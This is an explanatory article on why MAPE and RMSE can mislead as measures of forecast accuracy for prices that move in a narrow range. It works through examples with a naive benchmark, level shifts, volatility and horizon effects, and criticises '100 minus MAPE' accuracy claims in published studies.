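# Why MAPE and RMSE mislead as measures of forecast accuracy, especially for prices that move in a narrow range

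## How forecast errors are turned into MAE, RMSE and MAPE

A forecast predicts the value of a quantity, such as next month's sales, tomorrow's temperature or the closing price of a share. Once the actual values are known, forecasters usually summarize how far off the forecasts were in a single figure. Two of the most common are the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). MAPE is the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual values. RMSE is a typical size of the errors in the unit of the series, such as dollars. For both, a smaller figure means the forecasts were closer to the actual values.

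A forecaster can get a low MAE, RMSE or MAPE without knowing anything about the future. Many prices move by only a percent or so in a day, so repeating today's price as the forecast for tomorrow will produce small errors.

RMSE and MAPE have been standard measures for decades. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported the first large forecasting competition, in which experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. Their five measures included MAPE and the mean squared error, whose square root is the RMSE. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, call RMSE and MAPE the primary measures of that competition and say researchers still use both widely. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Computational Finance* (2025), a systematic review, lists RMSE and the closely related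 mean absolute error (MAE) as the most common measures for forecasts of continuous quantities. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), which tests forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, relies mainly on RMSE and also reports MAPE.

### Errors, horizons and test periods

MAE, RMSE and MAPE are all calculated from the forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast. If a share closes at 102 dollars and the forecast was 100, the error is +2. If the forecast was 103, the error is −1. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) uses this order. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the actual value from the forecast, so a forecast that was too high has a positive error. The order doesn't affect MAE, RMSE or MAPE, because all three discard the sign.

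Every forecast also has a horizon, which is the time between when it is made and the date it is for. A forecast of Tuesday's closing price made at Monday's close has a horizon of one day. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, so an error figure for one-day forecasts doesn't show how large the errors of one-month forecasts are.

A single error reveals little, since a good method can have bad luck. Forecasters therefore collect errors over a test period, a stretch of data not used to fit the method, because a method usually matches the data it was fitted to better than new data. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* describes forecasts within the fitting data as not completely "honest", because data on both sides of each observation help to determine them. When developing models, Makridakis and colleagues left out the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly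 series and the last 18 of each monthly series.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last known data point the forecast origin. If the origin stays fixed at the end of the history, the forecaster predicts the whole test period at once, so the tenth forecast is made ten days ahead. If the origin rolls forward, the forecaster sees each day's actual price before forecasting the next, so every forecast is made one day ahead.

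The level of a series is the typical size of its values, and its range is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the period. A share that trades between 98 and 102 dollars has a level of about 100 dollars and a range of 4 dollars, which is narrow because it is small compared with the level.

Suppose such a share closes at 100 dollars on both days of a two-day history. Over the next ten days, the test period, it closes at 101, 102, 101, 102, 101, 100, 99, 98, 99 and 100.

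### From ten errors to one figure

A forecaster who predicts 100 dollars for each of the ten days makes errors of +1, +2, +1, +2, +1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. The mean error is +0.30 dollars, so the forecasts were slightly too low on average. Forecasters call this tendency to err in one direction bias. The mean error is a poor guide to how far off the forecasts were, because errors of +2 and −2 average to zero.

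The simplest remedy is to drop the signs before averaging, and the result is the mean absolute error. In the formulas, $y_t$ is the actual value on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast for that day, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is the error and $n$ is the number of forecasts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

The ten errors without their signs add up to 11 dollars, so the MAE, the average size of the forecast's errors, is 1.10 dollars.

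Squaring also removes the signs, since the square of a negative number is positive. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared error (MSE), and its square root is the RMSE:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

For the constant forecast, the squared errors add up to 17 and the MSE is 1.70 squared dollars, a unit that is hard to picture. Taking the square root converts this back to dollars and gives an RMSE of $1.30.

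The RMSE is higher than the MAE unless all the errors have the same size, in which case the two are equal. This is because squaring gives large errors extra weight. A miss of 2 dollars adds four times as much to the sum of squared errors as a miss of 1 dollar. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 units for ten months while the forecast stays at 11, so the MAE and the MSE are both 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, the MAE rises to 1.8, but the MSE rises to 9 and the RMSE to 3.

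MAPE includes one more step. It divides the size of each error by that day's actual value, and only then takes the average:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

On the first test day, the constant forecast misses by 1 dollar when the price is 101, which is 0.99% of the price. On the eighth, it misses by 2 dollars when the price is 98, which is 2.04%. The average of these percentage errors over all ten days is the MAPE, 1.10%.

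MAPE has no unit because the division cancels the dollars, and this is a large part of its appeal. *Error measures* points out that an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product with average sales of about 2,000 and poor for one with average sales of 30. A percentage error seems possible to judge without knowing the product. However, MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero, and it tends to favor forecasts that are too low. Neither drawback is what makes it misleading for a share price near 100 dollars, since the divisor is then far from zero and barely changes. At that level, one dollar is about one percent, so MAE and MAPE are almost the same number.

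### The naive forecast and the random walk

Writing down 100 every day ignores all the news that arrives during the test period. A slightly more attentive forecaster could repeat the latest price each day. This is the naive forecast, which forecasters also call persistence or no-change:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t$$

The naive forecast requires no model and no data beyond the last observation, yet it can be very hard to beat. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites work by Morlidge, who found that half of the forecasts in several businesses did not improve on it.

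There is one kind of series on which nobody can expect to beat it at all. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable change:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the next day's change. It is zero on average, and nothing in the past gives any hint of its size or direction. Suppose a forecaster tries to improve on the naive forecast by adding some amount $d$ to the last price, perhaps because the price has risen three days in a row. The error is then $\varepsilon_{t+1} - d$. Since $d$ has no connection with the coming change, the expected squared error is

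$$E\left[(\varepsilon_{t+1}-d)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + d^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the daily changes. The forecaster can do nothing about $\sigma^2$, and any $d$ other than zero makes the total larger. The best choice is to add nothing, which is the naive forecast. The same choice minimizes the expected absolute error, provided that rises and falls of any given size are equally likely.

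This result holds in expectation. Over a particular ten days, another forecast may well do better. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute any such win on a random walk to pure chance, and argue that a large enough dataset should show that it is spurious.

Some real prices come very close to a random walk. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, examined the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009 (2,669 observations). The average daily change was 0.0000887 dollars, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and earlier changes did not help predict later ones. Nau attributes this to traders, who would quickly exploit any easily predictable movement and so remove it. The standard deviation of the daily changes was 0.00775 dollars, which is also roughly the RMSE of the naive forecast one day ahead. For a forecast 20 trading days ahead,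 Nau gives 0.035 dollars, because the typical error on a random walk grows with the square root of the horizon.

Some prices also drift, meaning their average change is not zero. Nau found that the S&P 500 grew by about 0.57% a month between 1950 and 2009. The naive forecast misses this growth, but the monthly changes had a standard deviation of 4.2%, so the growth accounts for very little of the error in any one month.

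The naive forecast can look more accurate on a chart than it is. *Simple forecasting models* explains that one-step-ahead forecasts of this kind follow exactly the same path as the data, one period late. When the chart covers hundreds of days, the two lines nearly coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the illusion to the short horizontal distance between the lines, which catches the eye, whereas the forecast error is the vertical distance.

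### Three forecasts of the same ten prices

The share price from earlier rises or falls by exactly one dollar on each test day, five times up and five times down. Someone tossing a coin every morning could have produced it. Besides the constant 100 and the naive forecast, consider a forecaster who takes the average of the last two prices, a common way of smoothing out daily ups and downs. All three forecasts look one day ahead, and the errors are in parentheses:

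| Test day | Actual price | Naive | Average of last two | Constant 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 (+1) | 100 (+1) | 100 (+1) |
| 2 | 102 | 101 (+1) | 100.5 (+1.5) | 100 (+2) |
| 3 | 101 | 102 (−1) | 101.5 (−0.5) | 100 (+1) |
| 4 | 102 | 101 (+1) | 101.5 (+0.5) | 100 (+2) |
| 5 | 101 | 102 (−1) | 101.5 (−0.5) | 100 (+1) |
| 6 | 100 | 101 (−1) | 101.5 (−1.5) | 100 (0) |
| 7 | 99 | 100 (−1) | 100.5 (−1.5) | 100 (−1) |
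| 8 | 98 | 99 (−1) | 99.5 (−1.5) | 100 (−2) |
| 9 | 99 | 98 (+1) | 98.5 (+0.5) | 100 (−1) |
| 10 | 100 | 99 (+1) | 98.5 (+1.5) | 100 (0) |

The formulas turn these errors into the following results:

| Forecast | MAE (dollars) | RMSE (dollars) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| Average of last two | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.05% |
| Constant 100 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.10% |

The naive forecast is off by one dollar every day, so its MAE and RMSE are equal. The average of the last two prices is more accurate than the naive forecast while the price zigzags on days 3 to 5, and less accurate while the price keeps falling from day 6 to day 8. The constant forecast is right twice and off by 2 dollars three times. Those larger errors raise its RMSE to 30% above that of the naive forecast, although its MAE is only 10% higher.

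The naive forecast always predicts no change, so it gives no direction. The average only blends two prices that are already known, and the forecaster could have written down all ten values of the constant before the test period began. Yet all three percentages look excellent, and a reader told only that a model had forecast a share price with an average error of 1.1% might well be impressed.

*Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which forecasts closing prices and reports MAPE, acknowledges that even a trivial model that uses today's price as its forecast for tomorrow can achieve a low MAPE. More generally, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, we can't tell whether a MAPE of 1% is high or low for a given series. Measures such as relative MAE and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) provide a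 benchmark by dividing a forecast's MAE by that of a simple alternative. MAPE instead divides each error by the price, which in this example is about a hundred times as large as its daily change.

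## Why a narrow price range makes MAPE small whatever the forecast

Because the share price stays between 98 and 102 dollars over the ten test days, MAPE divides every error by nearly the same number. Dividing first and then averaging therefore gives almost the same result as averaging first and dividing once:

$$\text{MAPE} \approx \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{level}}$$

How good this approximation is depends on the range. Let $L$ be the lowest actual price in the test period and $U$ the highest, with $L$ above zero. An error of a given size is the smallest percentage when the price is $U$ and the largest when the price is $L$. Averaged over all days, this gives

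$$\frac{\text{MAE}}{U} \;\le\; \text{MAPE} \;\le\; \frac{\text{MAE}}{L}$$

The naive forecast has an MAE of 1 dollar, so its MAPE must be between 0.98% and 1.02%. For a share near 200 dollars, the same MAE would give a MAPE of about 0.5%. A MAPE can therefore be small because the errors are small or because the price is high, and the forecaster doesn't control the price.

### The largest possible MAPE inside a range

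A forecaster who has seen a chart of the last few weeks will rarely predict a price far outside the usual range. Suppose that the forecasts, like the actual prices, all lie between $L$ and $U$. No error can then be larger than the range, $U - L$, and no divisor can be smaller than $L$. It follows that

$$\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right| \le \frac{U-L}{L}$$

The percentage error reaches this limit only when the price is at the bottom of the range and the forecast is at the top. For a range of 98 to 102 dollars, the limit is 4/98, or 4.08%. No day's error can exceed this, so the average can't either, and every forecast inside the range has a MAPE below 4.1%.

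For the ten test days, the worst possible forecasts within the range are 98 dollars whenever the actual price is above 100 and 102 dollars whenever it is below. On the two days when the price is exactly 100, either forecast is equally bad. These forecasts miss by 3.10 dollars on average and have a MAPE of 3.09%. If accuracy is defined as 100% minus MAPE, they are 96.9% accurate.

A forecaster could also pick each forecast at random between 98 and 102 dollars, with every value equally likely. The expected MAPE would be 1.42%, compared with 1.00% for the naive forecast. The random forecasts are 42% further off on average, but the two MAPEs differ by less than half a percentage point, and both look excellent.

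The limit doesn't apply to forecasts outside the range. Predicting 150 dollars every day would give a MAPE of 50%, so MAPE is useful for detecting absurd forecasts, but it is much less informative about forecasts someone might seriously propose.

The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives a real example of forecasting the Dow Jones share index over 42 trading days in 1994. One method predicts the average of the previous 250 daily values for all 42 days. Its forecasts were off by 142.4 points on average, 2.6 times the naive forecast's average error of 54.4 points. Their MAPEs were 3.66% and 1.40%, so MAPE ranks the two methods correctly and shows about the same ratio between their errors. But a reader who saw only the 3.66% would have no reason to suspect that the method was so much worse than the naive forecast.

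### The same errors at a different level

To test how much MAPE depends on the price level, we can add the same amount to every actual price and every forecast. The errors don't change, because the added amount cancels when we subtract each forecast from the actual price. Any change in MAPE must therefore come from the level alone.

This shift can be given a financial meaning. Imagine an envelope that contains one share and 900 dollars in cash. Forecasting the value of the envelope is precisely as hard as forecasting the share price, since the cash never changes. Yet the naive MAPE falls from 1.00% to 0.10%. Now imagine an investor who owns one share and owes 90 dollars. The investor's position is worth between 8 and 12 dollars, and the naive MAPE rises to 9.87%. The table includes larger debts as well:

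| Added to every price | Range (dollars) | Naive MAE (dollars) | Naive MAPE | Limit, (U − L)/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +900 | 998 to 1,002 | 1.00 | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 0 | 98 to 102 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 4.08% |
| −90 | 8 to 12 | 1.00 | 9.87% | 50% |
| −97 | 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 38.17% | 400% |
| −97.99 | 0.01 to 4.01 | 1.00 | 1,045% | 40,000% |
| −98 | 0 to 4 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

The level researchers choose for simulated data affects every MAPE they calculate. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series, most of which have a level of about 100 so that percentage errors are defined. In one type of series, 70% of each deviation from 100 carries over to the next period, and a random shock with a standard deviation of 2 is added. The values then have a standard deviation of about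 2.8, and forecasting 100 every time would give a MAPE of about 2.2%. With a level of 1,000 and the same shocks, forecasting 1,000 every time would give a MAPE of 0.22%. The paper relies mainly on MASE, which avoids this problem because it does not change when the level shifts.

Unlike the envelope, a real share that costs 1,000 dollars usually moves by much more than 1 dollar a day. This is the best argument for dividing by the price. If a company splits each share into ten, the price, the forecasts and the errors all shrink to a tenth, and the MAPE stays the same. The same is true whenever prices and forecasts are multiplied by a constant, as in converting dollars into euros at a fixed rate, but adding a constant to both changes the MAPE. Two assets at the same price can also differ greatly in how much they move, and MAPE will be lower for the one that moves less, even if neither forecaster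 knows anything about the future.

### Prices at or near zero

The bottom of the table shows the opposite problem. When the debt is 97.99 dollars, the position is worth one cent on the eighth day. The naive forecast is off by one dollar that day, as on every other day, but one dollar is 10,000% of one cent, so that day adds 1,000 percentage points to the ten-day average.

With one more cent of debt, the position is worth nothing on that day, and MAPE requires a division by zero. Some forecasting software drops every period in which the actual value is zero. Here that would reduce the MAPE from 1,045% to 50%, the average over the remaining nine days, though the one-cent shift changes no forecast error. Kolassa, in an answer on the statistics site Cross Validated, objects that dropping these periods implies that we don't care what the forecast was when the actual value was zero.

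*NSW-EPNews* (2025), which tests forecasts of Australian electricity prices, notes that MAPE can become unstable or undefined because these prices are occasionally close to zero. It removes prices of exactly zero before calculating MAPE, but a few prices slightly above zero can still dominate the average.

Zeros are even more common in sales of products that customers buy only occasionally. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated such a product with a 30% chance of a sale in each period, so about 70% of the actual values are zero. A test period of 12 values will almost always contain at least one zero.

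Forecasting returns, the percentage changes in a price, avoids dividing by a high price level, but returns are close to zero and often negative. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* uses the example of monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, which include exact zeros and negative values, so their percentage errors can be infinite. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly see papers with inadequate evaluations, including some that calculate MAPE for series with values between −1 and 1. They suspect that the researchers consider MAPE suitable for any time series.

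Even without exact zeros, MAPE is useless for judging the simplest forecast of returns, because it is always 100%. Predicting that a price won't change is the same as predicting a return of zero, so the error is always as large as the actual return, whether that is 1%, −3% or 0.2%. The naive forecast in the ten-day example therefore has a MAPE of 1.00% when we express it as a price and exactly 100% when we express it as a return, although the prediction is the same.

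*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) uses MAE for returns instead, and compares each model's MAE with that of the zero-return forecast. Both MAEs are in the same unit, so comparing them doesn't require dividing by the returns.

### Why percentages need a meaningful zero

Dividing an error by the actual value makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity. Statisticians call a scale with such a zero a ratio scale. Dollars are an example, since zero dollars is no money and 20 dollars is twice as much as 10. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes MAPE as relevant only for ratio-scaled data.

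Temperature is the standard counterexample. Neither 0 °C, the freezing point of water, nor 0 °F is an absence of heat, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* concludes that percentage errors make no sense for temperature forecasts on either scale. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which the Royal Meteorological Society's *The highs, lows and feels of temperature* describes as the point where matter has its lowest possible energy.

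According to Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, temperature forecasts for a couple of days ahead are often within 3 °F of the actual value. Suppose the forecast for a spring day is 53 °F and the actual temperature is 50 °F. The percentage error depends on the thermometer:

| Scale | Actual | Forecast | Size of error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 53 | 3 | 6.0% |
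| Celsius | 10 | 11.67 | 1.67 | 16.7% |
| Kelvin | 283.15 | 284.82 | 1.67 | 0.6% |

One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, so converting Celsius to kelvin only adds 273.15 to the temperature, just as putting 900 dollars in the envelope adds a fixed amount. On a day at exactly 0 °C, the percentage error would be undefined in Celsius, 9.4% in Fahrenheit and again 0.6% in kelvin.

Of the three, only the kelvin figure is a legitimate percentage, but it is still a poor guide to the quality of the forecast. In a month when temperatures stay between 5 and 15 °C, the range in kelvin is 278.15 to 288.15, and no forecast within it can have a percentage error above 3.6%. Share prices also have a meaningful zero, so MAPE is a valid calculation for them, but over a few weeks most prices stay far from zero and move little compared with their distance from it.

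### How volatility and horizon determine the naive MAPE

Over several years, a price can move so far that the limit $(U-L)/L$ becomes too large to be useful. In the test period of *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, the S&P 500 rose from about 4,500 to more than 6,000 points, which puts the limit at 33% or more. MAPEs for one-day forecasts can still be small, because the price has only one day to move from its last known value.

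How small they are depends on volatility, the standard deviation of the percentage changes. The error of the naive forecast is the change in the price, so its percentage error is almost the same as the percentage change. (MAPE divides by the new price and the percentage change by the old one, which makes little difference when changes are small.) The naive MAPE is thus roughly the average size of the percentage changes, ignoring sign. For normally distributed changes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this average is

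$$E|x| = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

A share with a daily volatility of 1% therefore has a naive MAPE of about 0.8% one day ahead. Nau found that monthly changes in the S&P 500 had a standard deviation of 4.2%, which gives a naive MAPE of about 3.4% one month ahead. In the ten-day example, the ratio of naive MAPE to volatility is 1 instead of 0.8 because all the changes are the same size.

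Goldstein and Taleb (2007), in *We Don't Quite Know What We are Talking About When We Talk*, found that finance professionals seem to confuse the average size of price changes with their standard deviation, or volatility. The investment research site CXO Advisory reports that only 3 of the 87 professionals and students in the survey could work out one from the other. If a share moves by 1% a day on average, its daily volatility is about 1.25%. Confusing the two can make a useless model look good. Someone who expects a naive forecast to have a MAPE of 1% for a share with 1% daily volatility would see a model's MAPE of 0.9% as an improvement, when the naive forecast's MAPE would be 0.8%.

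The factor of 0.8 is only a guide, because real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce, and squaring gives those days extra weight in the standard deviation. Goldstein and Taleb put the standard deviation at 25% above the average absolute change for normally distributed changes, and at up to 90% above it in some markets with many extreme changes. At 90%, the naive MAPE is only about half the volatility, so a model would have to reach an even lower MAPE to beat the naive forecast.

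The horizon matters just as much. Since the typical change on a random walk grows with the square root of the horizon, the naive MAPE at a horizon of $h$ days is roughly

$$\text{MAPE}_h \approx 0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility. For a calm, a moderate and a turbulent price, this gives:

| Daily volatility | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 25 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
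| 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 12.0% |

All nine figures belong to the naive forecast. The largest is 60 times the smallest.

The Dow Jones example fits this pattern fairly well. In the 250 days before the test period, the index moved by an average of about 16.4 points a day, or roughly 0.4% of its level. The naive MAPE of 1.40% is more than three times as high because it averages forecasts made between 1 and 42 days ahead. The square-root rule would give about 1.9%, but a difference of that size is unsurprising for a single stretch of 42 days.

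Suppose a company advertises share price forecasts with a MAPE of 2%. For a share with a daily volatility of 1%, that would be two and a half times the naive forecast's error if the forecasts were for the next day, but half of it if they were for 25 days ahead. Without knowing the horizon and the volatility, nobody can tell whether the company's forecasts are better than the naive forecast. More generally, Armstrong and Collopy point out that percentage errors adjust for the scale of a series, while a comparison with the naive forecast also adjusts for how much the series changes over the horizon.

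Published results can be just as hard to judge. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) tested four models on the closing price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 800 trading days. Their MAPEs ranged from 0.785% to 1.318%. If SPY's daily volatility in that period was 1%, a one-day-ahead naive forecast would have had a MAPE of about 0.8%, lower than that of three of the four models. If the volatility was 1.7%, the naive MAPE would have been about 1.36%, and all four models would have beaten it.

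## Why 100 minus MAPE is not a rate of accuracy

A MAPE of 1% sounds good, and "99% accurate" sounds even better. To get from one to the other, companies subtract the MAPE from 100%:

$$\text{accuracy} = 100\% - \text{MAPE}$$

MAPE and 100 minus MAPE contain the same information, but most people will take "99% accurate" to mean that the forecasts were right 99% of the time, which the formula doesn't measure.

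### Accuracy figures in demand planning

Demand planners forecast how much of each product customers will buy so that companies can order materials and schedule production. Arkieva, a planning software company, explains that some companies report their results as 100 minus MAPE. Iorio notes in *Forecast Accuracy Benchmarks* (2026) that accuracy figures appear in executive reviews and performance scorecards, and that companies judge planners by them.

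Executives also react differently to the two figures. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* reprints a letter from David Hawitt, a planning manager at a technology company. Hawitt found over many years that reporting a 40% error tended to provoke knee-jerk reactions and unrealistic goals, while reporting 60% accuracy led executives to ask what they could do to improve it. Hawitt admits this isn't logical, since the two figures are equivalent.

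The subtraction causes trouble when errors are large. If a company forecasts sales of 30 units and sells 10, the error is 200% of the actual value and the accuracy is −100%. Hawitt gives −156% as an example of a result that makes no intuitive sense to management. One remedy, which Demand Planning's *MAPE and Bias* recommends, is to replace negative results with zero:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{MAPE})$$

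Setting negative accuracy to 0% hides the difference between bad forecasts and disastrous ones. If actual sales are 10 units, forecasts of 30 and 3,000 units both get 0%, although the second could leave the company with 2,990 unsold units. The result also depends on when the planner applies the rule. If the errors for two products are 0% and 200%, the MAPE is 100% and the accuracy is 0%. A planner who converts each error to an accuracy before averaging gets 50%.

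Michael Gilliland, a forecasting specialist who wrote the SAS post, prefers to divide by the larger of the forecast $F$ and the actual value $A$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{\sum |F - A|}{\sum \max(F, A)}\right)$$

Accuracy can't fall below zero if the error is divided by the larger of the forecast and the actual value. Gilliland concedes that a mathematician would find virtually nothing else of value in this measure, but he considers it an excellent choice for reports to management. One flaw is that it favors forecasts that are too high. A commenter on the post gives an example with actual sales of 50 units, for which a forecast of 70 is 71% accurate and a forecast of 30 is 60% accurate, although both are off by 20.

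These adjustments barely change the result for a price that moves in a narrow range. In the ten-day example, the forecast that averages the last two prices has a MAPE of 1.05%. Subtracting that from 100% gives an "accuracy" of 98.95%, with or without the rule about negative results, and Gilliland's formula gives 98.96%.

### Counting correct forecasts

In classification, accuracy is the share of cases assigned to the correct category. A spam filter that puts 990 of 1,000 emails in the right folder is 99% accurate. To calculate such a share for price forecasts, we first have to decide which forecasts count as correct.

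If only exact forecasts count, the two-day average is 0% accurate, because it misses by at least 50 cents every day. The constant forecast of 100 dollars is exactly right on two of the ten days, yet its accuracy according to MAPE is 98.90%, slightly lower than that of the two-day average.

The 98.95% also isn't the probability that the forecast is right, or that the price will be within 1.05% of the forecast. The price was that close on only five of the ten days.

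Some companies report the share of forecasts that fall within a chosen percentage of the actual value. Gilliland, in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, lists this among the less common measures in a survey in which 67% of respondents used MAPE or a weighted version of it. This share is a rate of accuracy because it counts correct forecasts, but it depends heavily on the percentage chosen. For the two-day average, 50% of forecasts fall within 1% of the actual value, and all of them fall within 2%.

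We can also check whether a price forecast got the direction right. A forecast above the latest price predicts a rise, and one below it predicts a fall. The two-day average predicts neither on the first day, when it equals the latest price. On the other nine days, it predicts that the price will reverse its last move. This is correct on days 3, 4, 5 and 9 and wrong on days 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

| Forecast | 100% − MAPE | Days with a predicted direction | Correct |
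|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99.00% | 0 | – |
| Average of last two | 98.95% | 9 | 4 |
| Constant 100 | 98.90% | 8 | 5 |

The constant forecast has the lowest accuracy according to MAPE but the best record on direction. Ten days are far too few to show that it can predict direction, since coin tosses could easily have matched that record.

*A new hybrid approach for crude oil price forecasting* (2020) measures accuracy on direction by multiplying the predicted change by the actual change, and counts the forecast as correct unless the product is negative. A forecast of no change always counts as correct, because the product is zero. The naive forecast, which always predicts no change, would therefore be 100% accurate on direction without ever predicting one.

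Real forecasts show a similar gap between the two kinds of accuracy. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* reports that a random forest, a machine-learning model, predicted the closing price of SPY with a MAPE of 0.785%. Subtracting that from 100% would make the model 99.2% accurate, but it predicted the direction correctly 61.2% of the time. For XGBoost, another machine-learning model, the figures were 99.1% and 58.5%.

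Always predicting a rise would be correct on every day that SPY rose, so getting the direction right 58.5% of the time is impressive only if SPY rose on clearly fewer than 58.5% of days. XGBoost got the direction right at least 90% of the time when it predicted especially large moves, but there were at most 20 such days, and the paper warns against treating those results as stable.

### Where the 99% comes from

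Anyone forecasting tomorrow's price already knows today's. In the ten-day example, repeating today's price as the forecast gives an accuracy of 99.00%. The two-day average takes more calculation and gives 98.95%, which is 0.05 percentage points worse.

Predicting the next day's change perfectly would raise the accuracy by only one percentage point, from the naive forecast's 99.0% to 100%. Halving the naive forecast's error would be a remarkable achievement for a share price, but would raise the accuracy only to 99.5%.

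For the envelope with 900 dollars in cash, the two-day average would be 99.9% accurate. One way to reduce this influence of the level is to divide the MAPE by that of another forecast before subtracting. SAS's *Know your forecastability (and maybe save your job)* (2015) describes a measure by the columnist Larry Lapide called percent of variation explained:

$$\text{PVE} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAPE}}{\text{MAPV}}\right)$$

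MAPV is the MAPE of a forecast that predicts the mean every time. The mean of the ten test prices is 100.30 dollars, which gives a MAPV of 1.10%. The two-day average has an accuracy of 98.95% when measured as 100 minus MAPE, but a PVE of 4.5%. The naive forecast has a PVE of 9.2%. However, the mean of the test period is known only afterwards, and it is easy to beat when a price has a strong trend. The naive forecast would then get a high PVE just by following the price.

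### Why fixed ratings don't work for prices

Researchers often rate a MAPE on a fixed scale. Montaño Moreno, Palmer Pol and colleagues (2013), in *Using the R-MAPE index as a resistant measure of forecast accuracy*, reproduce a well-known version:

| MAPE | Rating |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Highly accurate |
| 10% to 20% | Good |
| 20% to 50% | Reasonable |
| Above 50% | Inaccurate |

They attribute it to page 40 of C. D. Lewis's *Industrial and business forecasting methods* (1982), a short practical guide to two forecasting techniques, and describe the figures as typical values for industrial and business data. For such data, 10% may well be a demanding standard. In the survey that Gilliland discusses, the reported average forecast error was 39% for consumer packaged goods and 36% for chemicals, although Gilliland couldn't tell how those averages were calculated. By contrast, a naive one-day-ahead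 forecast for a share with a daily volatility of 1% has a MAPE of about 0.8%.

The scale has spread beyond sales. *A Study of the Strategic Alliance for EMS Industry* uses it for forecasts about electronics manufacturers, and *Comparative effectiveness analysis of univariate time-series forecasting models for disease mortality rates* uses it for deaths from heart disease. Openlayer's *MAPE (Mean Absolute Percentage Error)* (2026) still calls a MAPE under 10% excellent across most industries, though it adds that acceptable values depend on context and gives 20–30% as reasonable for fashion.

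When a price moves in a narrow range, a forecast will almost always get the top rating. In the ten-day example, a forecast of 91 dollars every day would be 7 dollars below the lowest price, but its MAPE would be 9.3%, which counts as "highly accurate".

*Forecasting Weekly Stock Price of Gold Futures (GCM5) Using ARIMA Box-Jenkins Method* (Adriansyah, 2025) applies the scale to forecasts of the price of gold futures, contracts to buy or sell gold at a later date. The paper uses ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past values, to predict a price of $3,289.73 for each of four weeks in April 2025. The forecast has a MAPE of 0.72%, which the paper rates "Very Accurate".

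That result is doubtful. The paper sets the four weeks aside for testing, but according to its abstract, the model used all 52 weekly prices, including those four. This model's one-week forecast should be close to the last price in its data. The last price before the test was $3,035.40, over $250 below the forecast, while the last price in the test was $3,287.51. It therefore looks as if the model's data included the prices it was supposed to predict.

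A forecast that repeated 3,035.40 dollars for all four weeks would have missed a rise of more than 200 dollars in the first week alone, but its MAPE would have been 7.7%, which is still "Very Accurate". Over the year of prices in the paper, a naive forecast made one week ahead would have had a MAPE of 1.6% and a largest error of 6.4%, so it would have earned the top rating every week.

The scale also fails to separate good models from much worse ones. *Gold Price Forecasting with Long Short Term Memory (LSTM) and ARIMAX Method* (Adila and Abdurakhman, 2025) describes a neural network's MAPE of 5.323% for weekly gold prices as excellent, although the paper's other model had a MAPE of 0.55%. Both models fall into the top band, despite the nearly tenfold difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model with the lower MAPE also used each week's opening price.

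A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. *Comparative Forecasting of Indonesian Stock Prices Using ARIMA and Support Vector Regression* (Amalia, Hayati and colleagues, 2025) calls a forecast "investor-grade" if its MAPE is below 5%. Its best model for the monthly share price of Telkom Indonesia had a MAPE of 2.01%, but the paper doesn't compare this with a naive forecast.

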